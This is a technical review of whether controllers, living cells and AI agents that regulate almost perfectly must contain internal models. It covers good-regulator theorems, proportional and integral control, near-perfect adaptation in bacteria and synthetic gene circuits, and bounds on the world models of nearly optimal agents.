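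This depends on the wide spread of prices. Wentworth's definition of a rich set requires only one distinguishing task for each pair of posteriors, however rare or unimportant. If a price near 61 cents came up on only one day in a thousand, forgetting the difference between 0.60 and 0.62 would cost at most 0.00001 euros a day. A general approximate version would need a further premise about how often the distinguishing tasks occur and how much a wrong choice in them reduces performance.

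Nobody seems to have published such a version of Wentworth's theorem. Wentworth and Harwood treat only exact optima. Nayebi's theorems about average regret come closest, and they include a premise of this kind, that enough of the tests have a large margin between the right choice and the wrong one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses a related question: what an agent's memory must contain if only its own experience indicates which task or environment it faces.

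### Building the tolerance into the goal

Virgo and colleagues define success as staying inside a "good set", rather than as getting the best score. The good set could be, for example, all situations in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once in it. An engineer who would also accept 18 °C or 26 °C can choose a larger good set. The theorem then applies unchanged, and every agent that met the stricter standard still qualifies.

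The model comes from the regulating set. An observer interprets each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with that internal state. For instance, the set might pair "heater on" with temperatures from 19 to 22 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that the system stays inside the set exactly when these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that is still possible.

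The theorem still holds when the good set is wider because it never requires the beliefs to be informative. If every temperature is acceptable, the observer may attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room has some temperature or other. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so only one belief, which never changes. The theorem therefore allows for imperfect performance, but it sets no minimum on how much the agent's internal states reveal about its environment.

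The good set also allows for small errors, but not for larger ones that are rare. A thermostat that keeps the room between 19 and 25 °C except for one cold hour each year fails the definition, because a regulating set can't include any state that eventually leads to that hour. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones is "not obvious". It therefore doesn't apply to a vent controller that errs at random on one day in a hundred.

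### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, makes the conclusion depend on how much a regulator achieves, so the regulator doesn't have to be near any optimum. He treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs that interact for a fixed time and produce a record x, such as a series of temperatures. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. It is small for a constant temperature and large for an irregular one. The regulator's achievement is

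Δ = K(record with the regulator off) − K(record with it on).

In place of a model, Ruffini uses the information that the two programs share, M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R). This is the number of bits saved by describing world and regulator together instead of separately. If each program has a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length, then

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language.

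The proof starts from the fact that a pair of programs with a long joint description has a low probability. The world's program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the record it produces without a regulator. When that record is complex, the joint description can be short only if the world and the regulator share information. With Δ = 20, for example, a pair that shares no information has a probability of at most about C divided by a million.

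Under this definition, an on/off thermostat counts as a regulator even though the temperature keeps cycling around the target. Ruffini points out that it lacks the integrator that the internal model principle requires for exact regulation. He acknowledges that a simple record alone proves little, because a simple world would produce one even without a regulator. Since no algorithm can compute K, he suggests estimating Δ with compression software. But compressed lengths are upper bounds on K, so the difference between two of them may be larger or smaller than the true Δ.

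A more serious problem is that the inequality applies to one pair of programs at a time. Ruffini infers from it that the total probability of all pairs with M(W:R) at least k bits below Δ is at most proportional to 2^(−k). This doesn't follow, because the number of such pairs can grow as fast as their individual probabilities shrink. For example, a world might print a random record of a million bits unless somebody presses an off switch, in which case it prints only zeros. A regulator that always presses the switch achieves a Δ of about a million bits. But its program is very short, so it shares little information with the world, because a program can't share more information than it contains. There are 2^1,000,000 such worlds, one for each possible record, and their combined share of the probability stays substantial however long the record is.

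A large Δ is therefore evidence that the world would have been complex without the regulator, but not that the regulator contains a model of similar size. Ruffini recommends running trivial regulators as a check. Comparing the regulator with the best constant regulator, instead of with no regulator, would reveal the off-switch case, because a constant regulator that presses the switch does equally well.

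## Does a controller that almost removes an error still need an internal model?

A controller can keep a car's speed or a room's temperature very close to its target without an internal model if its feedback is strong enough. The internal model principle requires a model only when the error must go to zero.

A cruise controller needs an integrator, which accumulates past errors, to hold a car at exactly the set speed on any slope. If the throttle depends only on the current error, its setting is the same whenever the error is zero, so the controller can hold the exact speed at no more than one steepness.

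### One per cent without a model

Let d be the error that a disturbance would cause without control, and let the controller's correction u add directly to it, leaving an error y = d + u. Proportional feedback sets u = −K·y, where the number K is the gain. Then y = d − K·y, and so

y = d/(1 + K).

A gain of 99 leaves 1 per cent of the disturbance, so a slope that would slow the car by 20 km/h slows it by 0.2 km/h. The controller only multiplies the current error by 99. A gain of 999 would leave 0.1 per cent. In this example, a proportional controller with a high enough gain can meet any tolerance above zero.

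The exact principle also requires regulation to keep working when the system's parameters change, and proportional feedback largely meets this condition. If the engine responds 20 per cent more weakly than expected, the remaining error rises from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent. A controller that measured the slope and applied a precalculated correction would leave an error of 20 per cent.

The proportional controller needs no memory because the remaining error still shows the size of the disturbance. Multiplying the 0.2 km/h error by 99 gives the required correction of 19.8 km/h, and on a slope twice as steep both the error and the correction double. When the error is exactly zero, it no longer shows the size of the disturbance, so the controller has to store that information.

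For the same reason, widening the target doesn't give an approximate version of the abstract principle. In Hepburn and Wonham's version, which Baltieri and colleagues examined, the system must eventually enter a set of target states and stay there. That set could include every state with an error of up to 1 per cent. But the theorem also assumes that the controller receives no outside input while the system is in the target set, whereas a proportional controller keeps reacting to the small errors there.

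### What a small error does require

For disturbances that vary over time, engineers describe a linear loop by its gain L at each frequency. L is a complex number whose size is the amplification and whose angle is the shift in timing. The loop reduces a disturbance at that frequency to a fraction 1/|1 + L| of its original size. If this fraction is at most ε, then |1 + L| is at least 1/ε. Since |1 + L| can't exceed 1 + |L|, it follows that

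|L| ≥ 1/ε − 1.

Reducing a disturbance to 1 per cent therefore requires a loop gain of at least 99 at its frequency, whatever the controller's design. The plant may supply part of this gain. If it amplifies its input tenfold, the controller needs a gain of only 9.9.

This necessity theorem also applies to near-optimal controllers. If we define the distance from the ideal structure as D = 1/|L|, then D is at most ε/(1 − ε), which goes to zero as ε does. In the limit the gain is infinite, which for a constant disturbance means the loop contains an integrator. Short of the limit, the theorem requires only amplification, so a slightly leaky integrator and a plain amplifier with the same gain at frequency zero satisfy it equally well.

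An internal model supplies high gain only at the disturbance's frequency. For a vibration at 10 radians per second, an oscillator in the controller tuned to that frequency has infinite gain there and much less elsewhere. But the tuning must be accurate. Suppose the controller's gain at frequency ω has size kω/|ω₀² − ω²|, where ω₀ is the oscillator's frequency and k its strength, and its correction again adds directly to the error. With k = 2, a vibration whose frequency differs from the oscillator's by 0.1 per cent leaves an error of about 1 per cent, and a difference of 1 per cent leaves an error of about 10 per cent.

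For a small mismatch Δ between the two frequencies, the remaining fraction of the error is about 2Δ/k. If that fraction is at most ε, Δ is at most about kε/2. A nearly perfect controller of this form must therefore have a nearly correct internal model if k is limited, but otherwise a stronger response can make up for any mismatch.

*Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the need for exact tuning is the main obstacle to applying the principle more widely. It calls integral control the clearest success of regulation theory, and an integrator has no frequency to tune. In its contrasting example, one pendulum has to follow another. The control law includes the damping and the strength of the restoring force of the pendulum being followed, and both values must be exact for the error to vanish. Slightly wrong values leave an error, which stronger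 feedback reduces.

### What high gain costs

High gain makes a controller follow its sensor's mistakes. If the sensor reads y + n instead of y, proportional feedback gives

y = d/(1 + K) − n·K/(1 + K).

At a gain of 99, the loop turns 99 per cent of the sensor's error into a real error. An integrator also follows a persistent sensor error, but it largely averages out fast noise.

High gain can also make a loop unstable, because the correction arrives late. Suppose the plant consists of three identical lags in series, like heat passing through three layers of a wall. A proportional loop around it becomes unstable at a gain of 8, so it can't reduce the steady error from a constant disturbance below 1/9 (11 per cent) of its uncontrolled size. Any linear controller that does better must do more than multiply the current error by a constant.

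Even here, it doesn't need an integrator. It can also respond to the error's rate of change:

u = −K·(y + T·dy/dt).

If T is at least a third of the time constant of one lag, the loop is stable at every gain, and K = 99 again leaves 1 per cent of the error. But responding to the rate of change amplifies fast noise even more.

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a more general limit in the 1940s. Let S = 1/(1 + L) be the fraction of a disturbance that remains at each frequency. If the loop's components are stable by themselves and its gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, then the area under ln|S| over all frequencies is zero. A loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must therefore amplify them at others. For instance, a loop that cuts all disturbances below 1 radian per second to 1 per cent and has no effect above 10 radians per second must amplify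 disturbances between those frequencies by about 67 per cent on average.

The same law applies to internal models, but they use less of the available area when the disturbance occupies a narrow band. An integrator removes a constant disturbance completely, yet the area under the logarithm of the sensitivity is finite. This gives engineers a reason to use an internal model even when the task doesn't strictly require one.

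### Trading accuracy for gain

The control literature distinguishes three standards of regulation, which Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, define by the size of the error after a long time:

- In asymptotic regulation, the error tends to zero.
- In approximate regulation, it eventually stays within some bound ε.
- In practical regulation, the designer can make ε as small as desired by tuning the controller.

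Proportional feedback achieves practical regulation in the car example, but only approximate regulation for the plant with three lags. Any of these kinds of regulation is robust if it survives small changes in the plant.

Bin, Bernard and Marconi (2020), in *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*, prove two results about a controller that learns its internal model while it operates, which they illustrate with an oscillator that has to follow a triangular wave of unknown frequency. First, the error eventually falls below a constant times the prediction error of the best model the controller could learn, so a good model is sufficient for good regulation. Second, raising the gain of the part that estimates the plant's state makes the error as small as desired, "no matter how wrong the internal model" is. A small error therefore doesn't imply that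 the controller has a good model.

A simple case shows how accuracy and gain replace each other. Let the controller subtract a prediction m of the disturbance and correct the rest by proportional feedback, so that y = d − m − K·y. Then

d − m = (1 + K)·y.

For controllers of this form with a maximum gain K, the bound r(ε) on the model's error is (1 + K)·ε. If K is at most 9 and the remaining error is at most 1 per cent of d, the prediction must be within 10 per cent of d. With a gain of 99, the prediction can be wrong by 100 per cent and the remaining error will still be within that limit, so the controller can meet it by predicting zero. The bound shrinks with ε, but it is useful only if K is well below 1/ε.

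### Nonlinear plants

In a linear loop, a sinusoidal disturbance produces steady signals only at its own frequency. Small changes to the plant alter the size and timing of the signal the controller has to supply, but not its frequency, so one oscillator is enough. In a nonlinear plant, the same disturbance can produce harmonics at two, three or more times the original frequency.

In Bin and colleagues' general result for such plants, an internal model removes only the harmonics it contains. A single integrator, for example, stores the running total of the error. If that total returns to the same value after each period, the errors over the period add up to zero, so the average error is zero. An oscillator similarly removes the component of the error at its own frequency. The result holds under small nonlinear changes to the plant, provided that the loop stays stable and the internal model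 settles into a repeating pattern, but it does not limit the size of the other harmonics.

They also prove that, for some problems, no smooth controller with finitely many internal variables can achieve robust asymptotic regulation. Their counterexample is the plant

dx/dt = sin t + q + u,

where x is the error and q is a small unknown term that depends continuously on the state of the disturbance generator. By varying q, one can add any combination of the first N harmonics and a constant, as long as their amplitudes are small enough. Describing such a combination takes 2N + 1 numbers. To cancel all of them exactly, the controller must be able to generate every combination by starting from different internal states.

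A smooth system with m internal variables can't generate a family of signals that takes more than m independent numbers to describe. A controller with ten variables, combined with the two-variable generator of sin t, gives m = 12. Signals made of a constant and six harmonics take 13 numbers to describe, so this system can't generate all of them. A larger controller has the same problem with more harmonics. The frequency of the original disturbance is known and fixed, so the difficulty comes entirely from small nonlinear changes in the plant.

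Proportional feedback solves the approximate version of this problem without any internal variables. With u = −K·x, the error eventually stays within 1/K times the largest value of |sin t + q|. If |q| never exceeds 0.1, a gain of 110 keeps the error within 0.01, whatever harmonics q contains. Exact robust regulation would require a controller that has infinitely many internal variables or isn't smooth, and Bin and colleagues leave open whether either would work. They conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal for uncertain nonlinear systems.

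Constant disturbances are an exception. If a control loop with an integrator is stable enough to begin with, it still removes small constant disturbances completely after small nonlinear changes to the plant.

### Infinitely many signals

Some linear problems also require an infinitely large internal model. Humaloja, Kurula and Paunonen (2017), in *Approximate Robust Output Regulation of Boundary Control Systems*, consider waves in a ring-shaped region, with sensors and actuators along part of the boundary. The output is the velocity at every point along a curve, which amounts to infinitely many outputs. The internal model principle requires a copy of the disturbance's dynamics for each output, so an exact robust controller must have infinitely many internal variables.

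Their approximate controller regulates only finitely many patterns of motion along the boundary. The disturbance has finitely many frequencies, and the controller models all of them for each chosen pattern. With three frequencies and ten patterns, for example, it needs 30 oscillators. The error in those ten patterns vanishes, so the exact principle still applies to them. The error in all other patterns stays bounded but need not vanish. Including more patterns makes the total error, averaged over short intervals, as small as the designer wants. If the plant then changes, the error remains bounded, but the designer can no longer choose the bound.

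A periodic signal with corners or jumps can contain infinitely many frequencies. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, mention disk drives and robot arms as machines that must follow such signals accurately. A triangular wave contains its basic frequency and all odd multiples of it, with rapidly falling amplitudes. If a controller removes the first component and leaves the others unchanged, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 12 per cent of the original signal. Removing the first two leaves 4.8 per cent, and removing the first three leaves 2.7 per cent. A controller that acts only at the frequencies it models must therefore model more of them as the allowed error shrinks, while one with high gain over the whole frequency range does not need to model any.

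A controller may also need less than a full internal model if regulation has to keep working under only certain changes in the plant, according to earlier work that Paunonen and Pohjolainen cite.

### The missing theorem

No published theorem appears to show that approximate regulation requires an internal model, or even an approximate one. Recent work on necessity still assumes that the error vanishes. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) extends the internal model principle to signals that never repeat, and shows that the controller must be able to generate all the required control signals while the error is identically zero. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) treats disturbances that grow like powers of time, and its controller contains one exact copy of their dynamics for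 each error signal.

Proportional feedback shows that such a theorem would be false without some limit on the controller. The theorem could plausibly assume limited gain, noise, or a limited range of frequencies in which the controller can act, since real controllers face these constraints. The bounds above for a mistuned oscillator and a wrong prediction suggest what the conclusion might look like, but each covers only one form of controller. A general theorem would also have to cover controllers that respond to the error's rate of change or combine several methods.

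Ruffini's inequality comes closest in form, because it relates the amount of regulation to the amount of information the regulator and the world share. But he explicitly doesn't require the regulator to contain a dynamical copy of anything, and his measure of regulation can miss good feedback. For a Gaussian random disturbance, the measure depends on the logarithm of the error's power, averaged over all frequencies. A version of Bode's law for loops that act in steps, with a delay, implies that linear feedback can't lower this average if the loop's components are stable on their own. Such a loop could reduce the size of the slow errors that matter by 99 per cent and still show no improvement on Ruffini's measure.

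Sepulchre and colleagues propose a different way to relax the task, which is to regulate only discrete events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes its lowest point. Many different motions produce the same sequence of events, so the controller needn't reproduce any one motion exactly. In a 1995 experiment they cite, Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, its spike times diverged across trials, but when they repeated the same fluctuating current, it spiked at nearly the same times in each trial. Sepulchre and colleagues ask how far one can relax exact calibration without giving up the internal model, and say that no theory of event regulation exists yet.

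## How do living cells adapt almost perfectly without a perfect integrator?

People stop noticing a smell a few minutes after entering a room, even though the smell is still there. Biologists call this adaptation, which means that a response returns to its starting level while the stimulus persists. Adaptation is perfect if the response returns exactly to that level, and robust if adaptation still occurs when the cell's parameters, such as its protein levels, change.

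A lasting stimulus affects a cell much as a long slope affects a cruise controller, so the internal model principle suggests that robust perfect adaptation requires an integrator. But as a cell grows, it dilutes the molecules it could use to store accumulated error. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, perfect adaptation "may be extremely rare", and near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

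### The integrator in a swimming bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When an attractant such as a nutrient binds to its receptors, the receptors become less active and the bacterium tumbles less often, so runs towards food last longer. This movement along chemical gradients is called chemotaxis. If the attractant level rises and then stays constant, the tumbling rate often returns very close to its old value.

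Methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors, make the adjustment. They raise a receptor's activity and so compensate for the bound attractant. One enzyme, CheR, adds them and another, CheB, removes them. In a 1997 model by Barkai and Leibler, CheR works at a constant rate r, while CheB acts only on active receptors. If CheB removes tags in proportion to the total activity A, the number of tags M changes according to

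dM/dt = r − b·A.

M stops changing only when the activity A equals r/b, whatever the level of attractant. It accumulates the difference between A and r/b, which makes it an integrator. Changing the amount of either enzyme changes the final activity, but the activity still returns to that new level.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified this structure in the model. They also argued that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control "in some form", but their claim does not cover near-perfect adaptation.

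It isn't clear that *E. coli* meets that premise. Mello and Tu (2003), in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, analysed a fuller model and found six conditions that together make adaptation perfect. One condition holds only if the enzyme amounts are exactly right, so strictly speaking, perfect adaptation in this model is not robust. Yet with realistic parameters, the model violated two of the six conditions and its error was still below 1 per cent.

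Mello and Tu then broke the conditions for perfect adaptation in their model. One condition is that CheR binds only to inactive receptors and CheB only to active ones. When one enzyme bound to all receptors equally, the error rose to only about 10 to 15 per cent, because the other's binding still depended on activity. When both did, little feedback remained and the model no longer adapted well. Another condition fixes the ratio of the two enzymes' speeds at each level of methylation, and doubling one of the four ratios caused errors of up to about 25 per cent. A fourfold change in the amount of CheR caused an error below 2 per cent with realistic parameters but above 50 per cent with less favourable ones. Near-perfect adaptation therefore doesn't require every condition to hold exactly, but in this model it does require some feedback from activity to methylation.

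### Why a growing cell forgets

A cell can store an accumulated error as the concentration of a molecule. As the cell grows, these molecules spread through a larger volume, so their concentration falls even if none break down. If it falls at a rate of γ = 0.02 per minute, the stored value halves in about 35 minutes.

To calculate the resulting error, let d be the change that a disturbance would cause in the cell's output without control. Let z be the stored quantity and g its effect on the output, so that the remaining error is y = d − g·z. The store fills at a rate proportional to the error and leaks at rate γ:

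dz/dt = k·y − γ·z.

When z stops changing, z = k·y/γ. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = d·γ/(γ + gk).

With γ = 0.02 per minute and gk = 1.98 per minute, 1 per cent of the disturbance remains. The error can't reach zero because dilution keeps emptying the store, and a nonzero error is needed to refill it. The loop gain for a constant disturbance is gk/γ = 99, the minimum any linear controller needs for an error of 1 per cent.

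*Nonlinear feedback drives homeostatic plasticity in H2O2 stress response* analyses a natural example, in which cells exposed to hydrogen peroxide make antioxidants that remove it. In the paper's linear model, the peroxide level inside the cell settles at a constant fraction of the outside level. This fraction has the same form as γ/(γ + gk) and would be zero if the antioxidants were not diluted.

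Cells can avoid one source of leakage, the breakdown of stored molecules at a rate that depends on how many there are, by saturating the enzyme that breaks them down. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* explains that a saturated enzyme is already working at full speed, so it removes the same number of molecules per minute however many there are. Dilution still removes a fixed share, though, and enzymes don't always stay saturated. *Robust and tunable signal processing in mammalian cells* reports that a controller encoded on temporarily introduced DNA gets worse as cell division dilutes the DNA, because its enzymes drop out of saturation.

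### Outrunning the leak

Since the error depends only on the ratio of gk to γ, faster accumulation can compensate for an unavoidable leak. Qian and Del Vecchio analysed this strategy mathematically in 2018 and called it quasi-integral control. Del Vecchio (2026) shows in *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* that the remaining error is proportional to the leak rate divided by the speed of the controller's reactions. Making those reactions ten times faster cuts a small error to about a tenth.

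Huang, Qian and Del Vecchio (2018), in *A quasi-integral controller for adaptation of genetic modules to variable ribosome demand*, tested the idea in bacteria. All of a cell's genes share its ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. Huang and colleagues measured how much of a fluorescent protein the cells made, then switched on a second gene that competed for ribosomes.

In the controller, the messenger RNA (the working copy of a gene) for the fluorescent protein also carries instructions for a sensor protein. The sensor triggers production of a small RNA that binds to the messenger RNA, and the cell then destroys both. When ribosomes become scarce, the cell makes less of the sensor and therefore less small RNA. More messenger RNA survives, so production of the fluorescent protein recovers.

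The difference between the amounts of the two RNAs stores the error. Destroying one molecule of each leaves this difference unchanged, but both kinds also decay separately, so the stored error leaks away. Huang and colleagues increased the gain by strengthening the site where ribosomes start making the sensor. With a strong promoter (the DNA sequence that starts the copying of a gene), going from low to high gain raised the share of output the circuit kept under competition from about 60 to about 90 per cent. With a weaker promoter, the share rose from about 50 to about 75 per cent. In a separate comparison, a high-gain circuit kept nearly 95 per cent of its output, while an unregulated circuit with a similar starting output kept 50 per cent.

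The recovery depended on gain, which is evidence that the controller was not a true integrator. With a negligible leak, the output should have recovered completely at every gain. Reducing the loss from about 50 per cent to about 5 per cent corresponds to a loop gain on the order of ten, although the linear formula is only a rough guide for so large a disturbance.

Raising the gain also has limits in cells. Huang and colleagues warn that too strong a response can saturate the promoter for the small RNA, which breaks the feedback loop. In *A coarse-grained bacterial cell model for resource-aware analysis and design*, higher gain lowers the error of a similar leaky controller, but producing its RNAs faster can sometimes make it unstable.

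Researchers have also built a quasi-integral controller in mammalian cells. It stores the error by adding phosphate groups to a protein and removing them, which is much faster than making new proteins. Del Vecchio reports that disturbances changed its output significantly less than they changed the output of a circuit without feedback. The mathematical analysis assumes constant disturbances and starting points near the steady state. For disturbances that vary over time, results so far cover only linear approximations of such controllers.

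### Proteins that cancel each other

Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, used proteins instead of RNA for the store because RNA breaks down quickly. In their design, which they call antithetic feedback, the cell makes one protein, Z₁, at a constant rate μ, and another, Z₂, at a rate θX, where X is the output. Z₁ raises the output. One molecule of each can bind together, which inactivates both, so without dilution

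d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θX.

The difference Z₁ − Z₂ is an integrator, and it stops changing only when X = μ/θ. Dilution makes the integrator leaky, but in simulations with realistic parameters the resulting error could be small.

Aoki and colleagues switched on an enzyme that breaks down the output protein. The circuit's output stayed virtually unchanged with feedback but fell by more than 40 per cent in most conditions without it. The controller worked this well only over about a threefold range of output levels, with measurable errors outside that range. A second version controlled growth by regulating an enzyme that the bacteria needed to make an amino acid. It kept the growth rate steady when the temperature fell from 37 to 30 °C, while growth without feedback slowed significantly.

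In the same paper, Ankit Gupta of Mustafa Khammash's group proved that any controller that brings the average output exactly to its target despite changes in the parameters must contain the antithetic arrangement, including two separate molecules that cancel each other. The theorem assumes that reactions happen at random, as they do in a cell with few copies of a molecule, and that the network under control is unknown. In a model without randomness, the arrangement is sufficient but not necessary.

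The theorem covers only perfect adaptation, so it doesn't apply to the experimental circuit once dilution has made its integrator leaky. A different controller might do almost as well on average in a noisy cell. The theorem also covers only averages, and individual cells tended to vary more with the feedback than without it.

### Structural theorems for networks of any size

Other theorems identify which networks can adapt perfectly. They don't divide a network into a controller and a part under control. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, proved that every network with robust perfect adaptation breaks down into modules of just two classes, although a network with hundreds of proteins may combine many such modules. They present the result as a complete list of the ways a biological network can satisfy the internal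 model principle.

In *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, Araujo and Liotta (2023) extended the analysis to any collection of interacting molecules. They found that adaptation always involves a form of integral control, but several integrals may work together to produce it. An engineer looking for one molecule that accumulates the error could therefore miss the integral control.

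These theorems concern perfect adaptation too. In *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, Araujo and Liotta define robust perfect adaptation as a property of the network's structure that doesn't depend on special parameter choices. Even a small leak breaks this property, although it may change the output by only 1 per cent. The theorems therefore don't rule out a near-perfect network with a different structure.

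### A search that allowed a 2 per cent error

In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) searched for networks that adapt almost perfectly. They considered networks of three enzymes: A receives the input, C produces the output, and B can regulate either. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on itself and each of the others. This gives 16,038 networks in which the input can affect the output. Ma and colleagues simulated each network with 10,000 sets of parameters, for a total of about 160 million circuits.

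A circuit counted as adaptive if, after a 20 per cent change in the input, its output first changed by more than 20 per cent and then returned to within 2 per cent of its starting level. Only about 0.01 per cent of the circuits qualified. Ma and colleagues called a network robust if more than 10 of its 10,000 parameter sets worked, and found 395 such networks. All of them contained at least one of two arrangements:

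- In a negative feedback loop with a buffer, B responds to the output and corrects it.
- In an incoherent feedforward loop, A affects C directly and also through B, with opposite effects.

This result comes close to a theorem that even approximate adaptation requires a specific structure. Such a theorem is possible when there are finitely many wirings, because a small enough error tolerance may rule out every other kind of network. But the result comes from a computer search, not a proof. The search covers only three enzymes and a sample of parameters, and it excludes networks that adapt in only a few of the sampled cases. A newer search method in *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* recovered 31 of the 395 networks, all within the two classes. However, that method favours simple networks, so its failure to find a third arrangement is weak evidence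 that none exists.

Ma and colleagues also derived exact conditions for perfect adaptation. In the feedback class, the rate at which B changes at steady state must not depend on the amount of B. Dilution violates this condition because it removes B in proportion to the amount present. A circuit with the required wiring can violate the condition slightly and still stay within the 2 per cent tolerance.

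Some networks in this class could avoid the leak altogether. Suppose B promotes its own production, so that

dB/dt = B·(p − q·C).

The steady output is then C = p/q. Dilution at rate γ changes it to (p − γ)/q, but this still doesn't depend on the input. The logarithm of B is the integrator here, and dilution shifts the target without making the integrator leaky. In principle, then, Del Vecchio's statement that any integrator in a cell will be leaky seems too broad. In practice, B's self-production would have to stay exactly proportional to B, and in the model of Ma and colleagues it does so only approximately. A change in the growth rate would also shift the target.

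### What the initial response adds

Adaptation is harder than keeping an output steady because the output must first respond to the stimulus. A very fast feedback loop can hold the output almost constant, but it also suppresses the initial response, so a bacterium with such a loop would barely respond to new food.

The leaky integrator shows what this requirement can force. After a sudden disturbance, the error starts at d and falls towards its final value with a time constant of 1/(γ + gk). If the response has to last at least a time T by this measure, γ + gk can be at most 1/T. If the final error may be at most a fraction ε of the disturbance, then γ/(γ + gk) ≤ ε. Together these give

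γ ≤ ε/T.

For a response time of half a minute and a final error of 1 per cent, the leak can be at most 0.02 per minute, so the store's memory time (1/γ) must be at least 50 minutes. Without the requirement on the initial response, a store with a leak of 20 per minute could also reach a 1 per cent error if gk were 1,980 per minute. Its memory time would be three seconds, but the response would be over in a few hundredths of a second.

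For feedback loops of this form, near-perfect adaptation therefore requires a nearly perfect integrator, and the allowed leak shrinks in proportion to ε. Feedforward loops don't need such a long memory. If B follows A with a delay of half a minute, the output can rise when A does and return when B catches up, even though B's memory lasts only half a minute. In the circuits that Ma and colleagues studied, B settles at a level proportional to A. A then pushes the output up and B pushes it down by the same factor, so the output settles at a level that doesn't depend on the input.

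Del Vecchio describes a feedforward circuit in mammalian cells in which a disturbance affects the output gene and an enzyme in the same way. The enzyme destroys the output gene's messenger RNA. If d is now the strength of gene expression, θ the strength of the enzyme's effect and δ the messenger RNA's ordinary decay rate, the output is proportional to

d/(δ + θd).

When θd is 99 times δ, halving d lowers the output by only 1 per cent, while an unregulated gene would lose half its output. If δ were zero, adaptation would be perfect, and Del Vecchio shows that a particular combination of the enzyme and messenger RNA concentrations would eventually integrate the error in the messenger RNA. An observer could calculate this integral from the two concentrations, even though the enzyme itself only follows the disturbance and no molecule in the circuit separately stores past errors.

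## How accurate a world model must a nearly optimal agent encode?

As with the integral in the feedforward circuit, an observer calculates the world model in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The observer calculates it from the agent's choices, and the theorem bounds the error.

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs an internal model of the world. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Other researchers thought an agent needs an internal model to achieve long sequences of goals.

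### The assumptions and the bound

Let P be the fixed probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can't make an irreversible mistake. This excludes, for example, a robot that might fall down a staircase it can't climb. The theorem also assumes a finite, fully observed environment with at least two actions, and a deterministic agent, which always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.

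Each sub-goal specifies a set of states or actions and one of three times: now, at the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If a sequence requires the robot to reach a door, push it and find it open at the next step, the robot fails if the first push doesn't open the door, even if a later push would.

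If the agent's failure rate is at most δ for every goal of depth up to n, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from its policy, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition whose probability P is 0.5, a goal depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 99 × 0.9 = 89.1. The square root of their ratio, about 0.0056, is 0.075, so the estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575. An observer doesn't know P in advance, but the bound is largest at P = 0.5, so no estimate from this agent can be off by more than 0.075.

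The bound depends much more on depth than on the failure rate, unless the failure rate is close to 1. For P = 0.5 it takes these values:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.333 | 0.745 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.101 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Estimating a transition's probability P from how often it happens in m observations gives a typical error of √(P(1 − P)/m). The theorem's bound equals this expression when m = (n − 1)(1 − δ)/2. For a depth n of 100 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the largest error the theorem allows is therefore the typical error of an estimate from about 45 direct observations.

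### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose that a robot can push a sticking door, which opens with probability 0.3. An observer wants to work out this number from the robot's choices without ever watching the door. The observer picks a number k and gives the robot a goal with two options:

- turn left now, and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes
- turn right now, and then have the door open on more than k of the next ten pushes.

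After its first turn, the robot can't improve its chances, because it can always get back to the closed door eventually and each push works with probability 0.3 whatever route the robot took. Turning left or right is therefore a bet on how many of the ten pushes will succeed. Cifuentes remarks that goals of this kind depend on nothing in the environment except the one transition probability.

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives the two bets these chances of winning:

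| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
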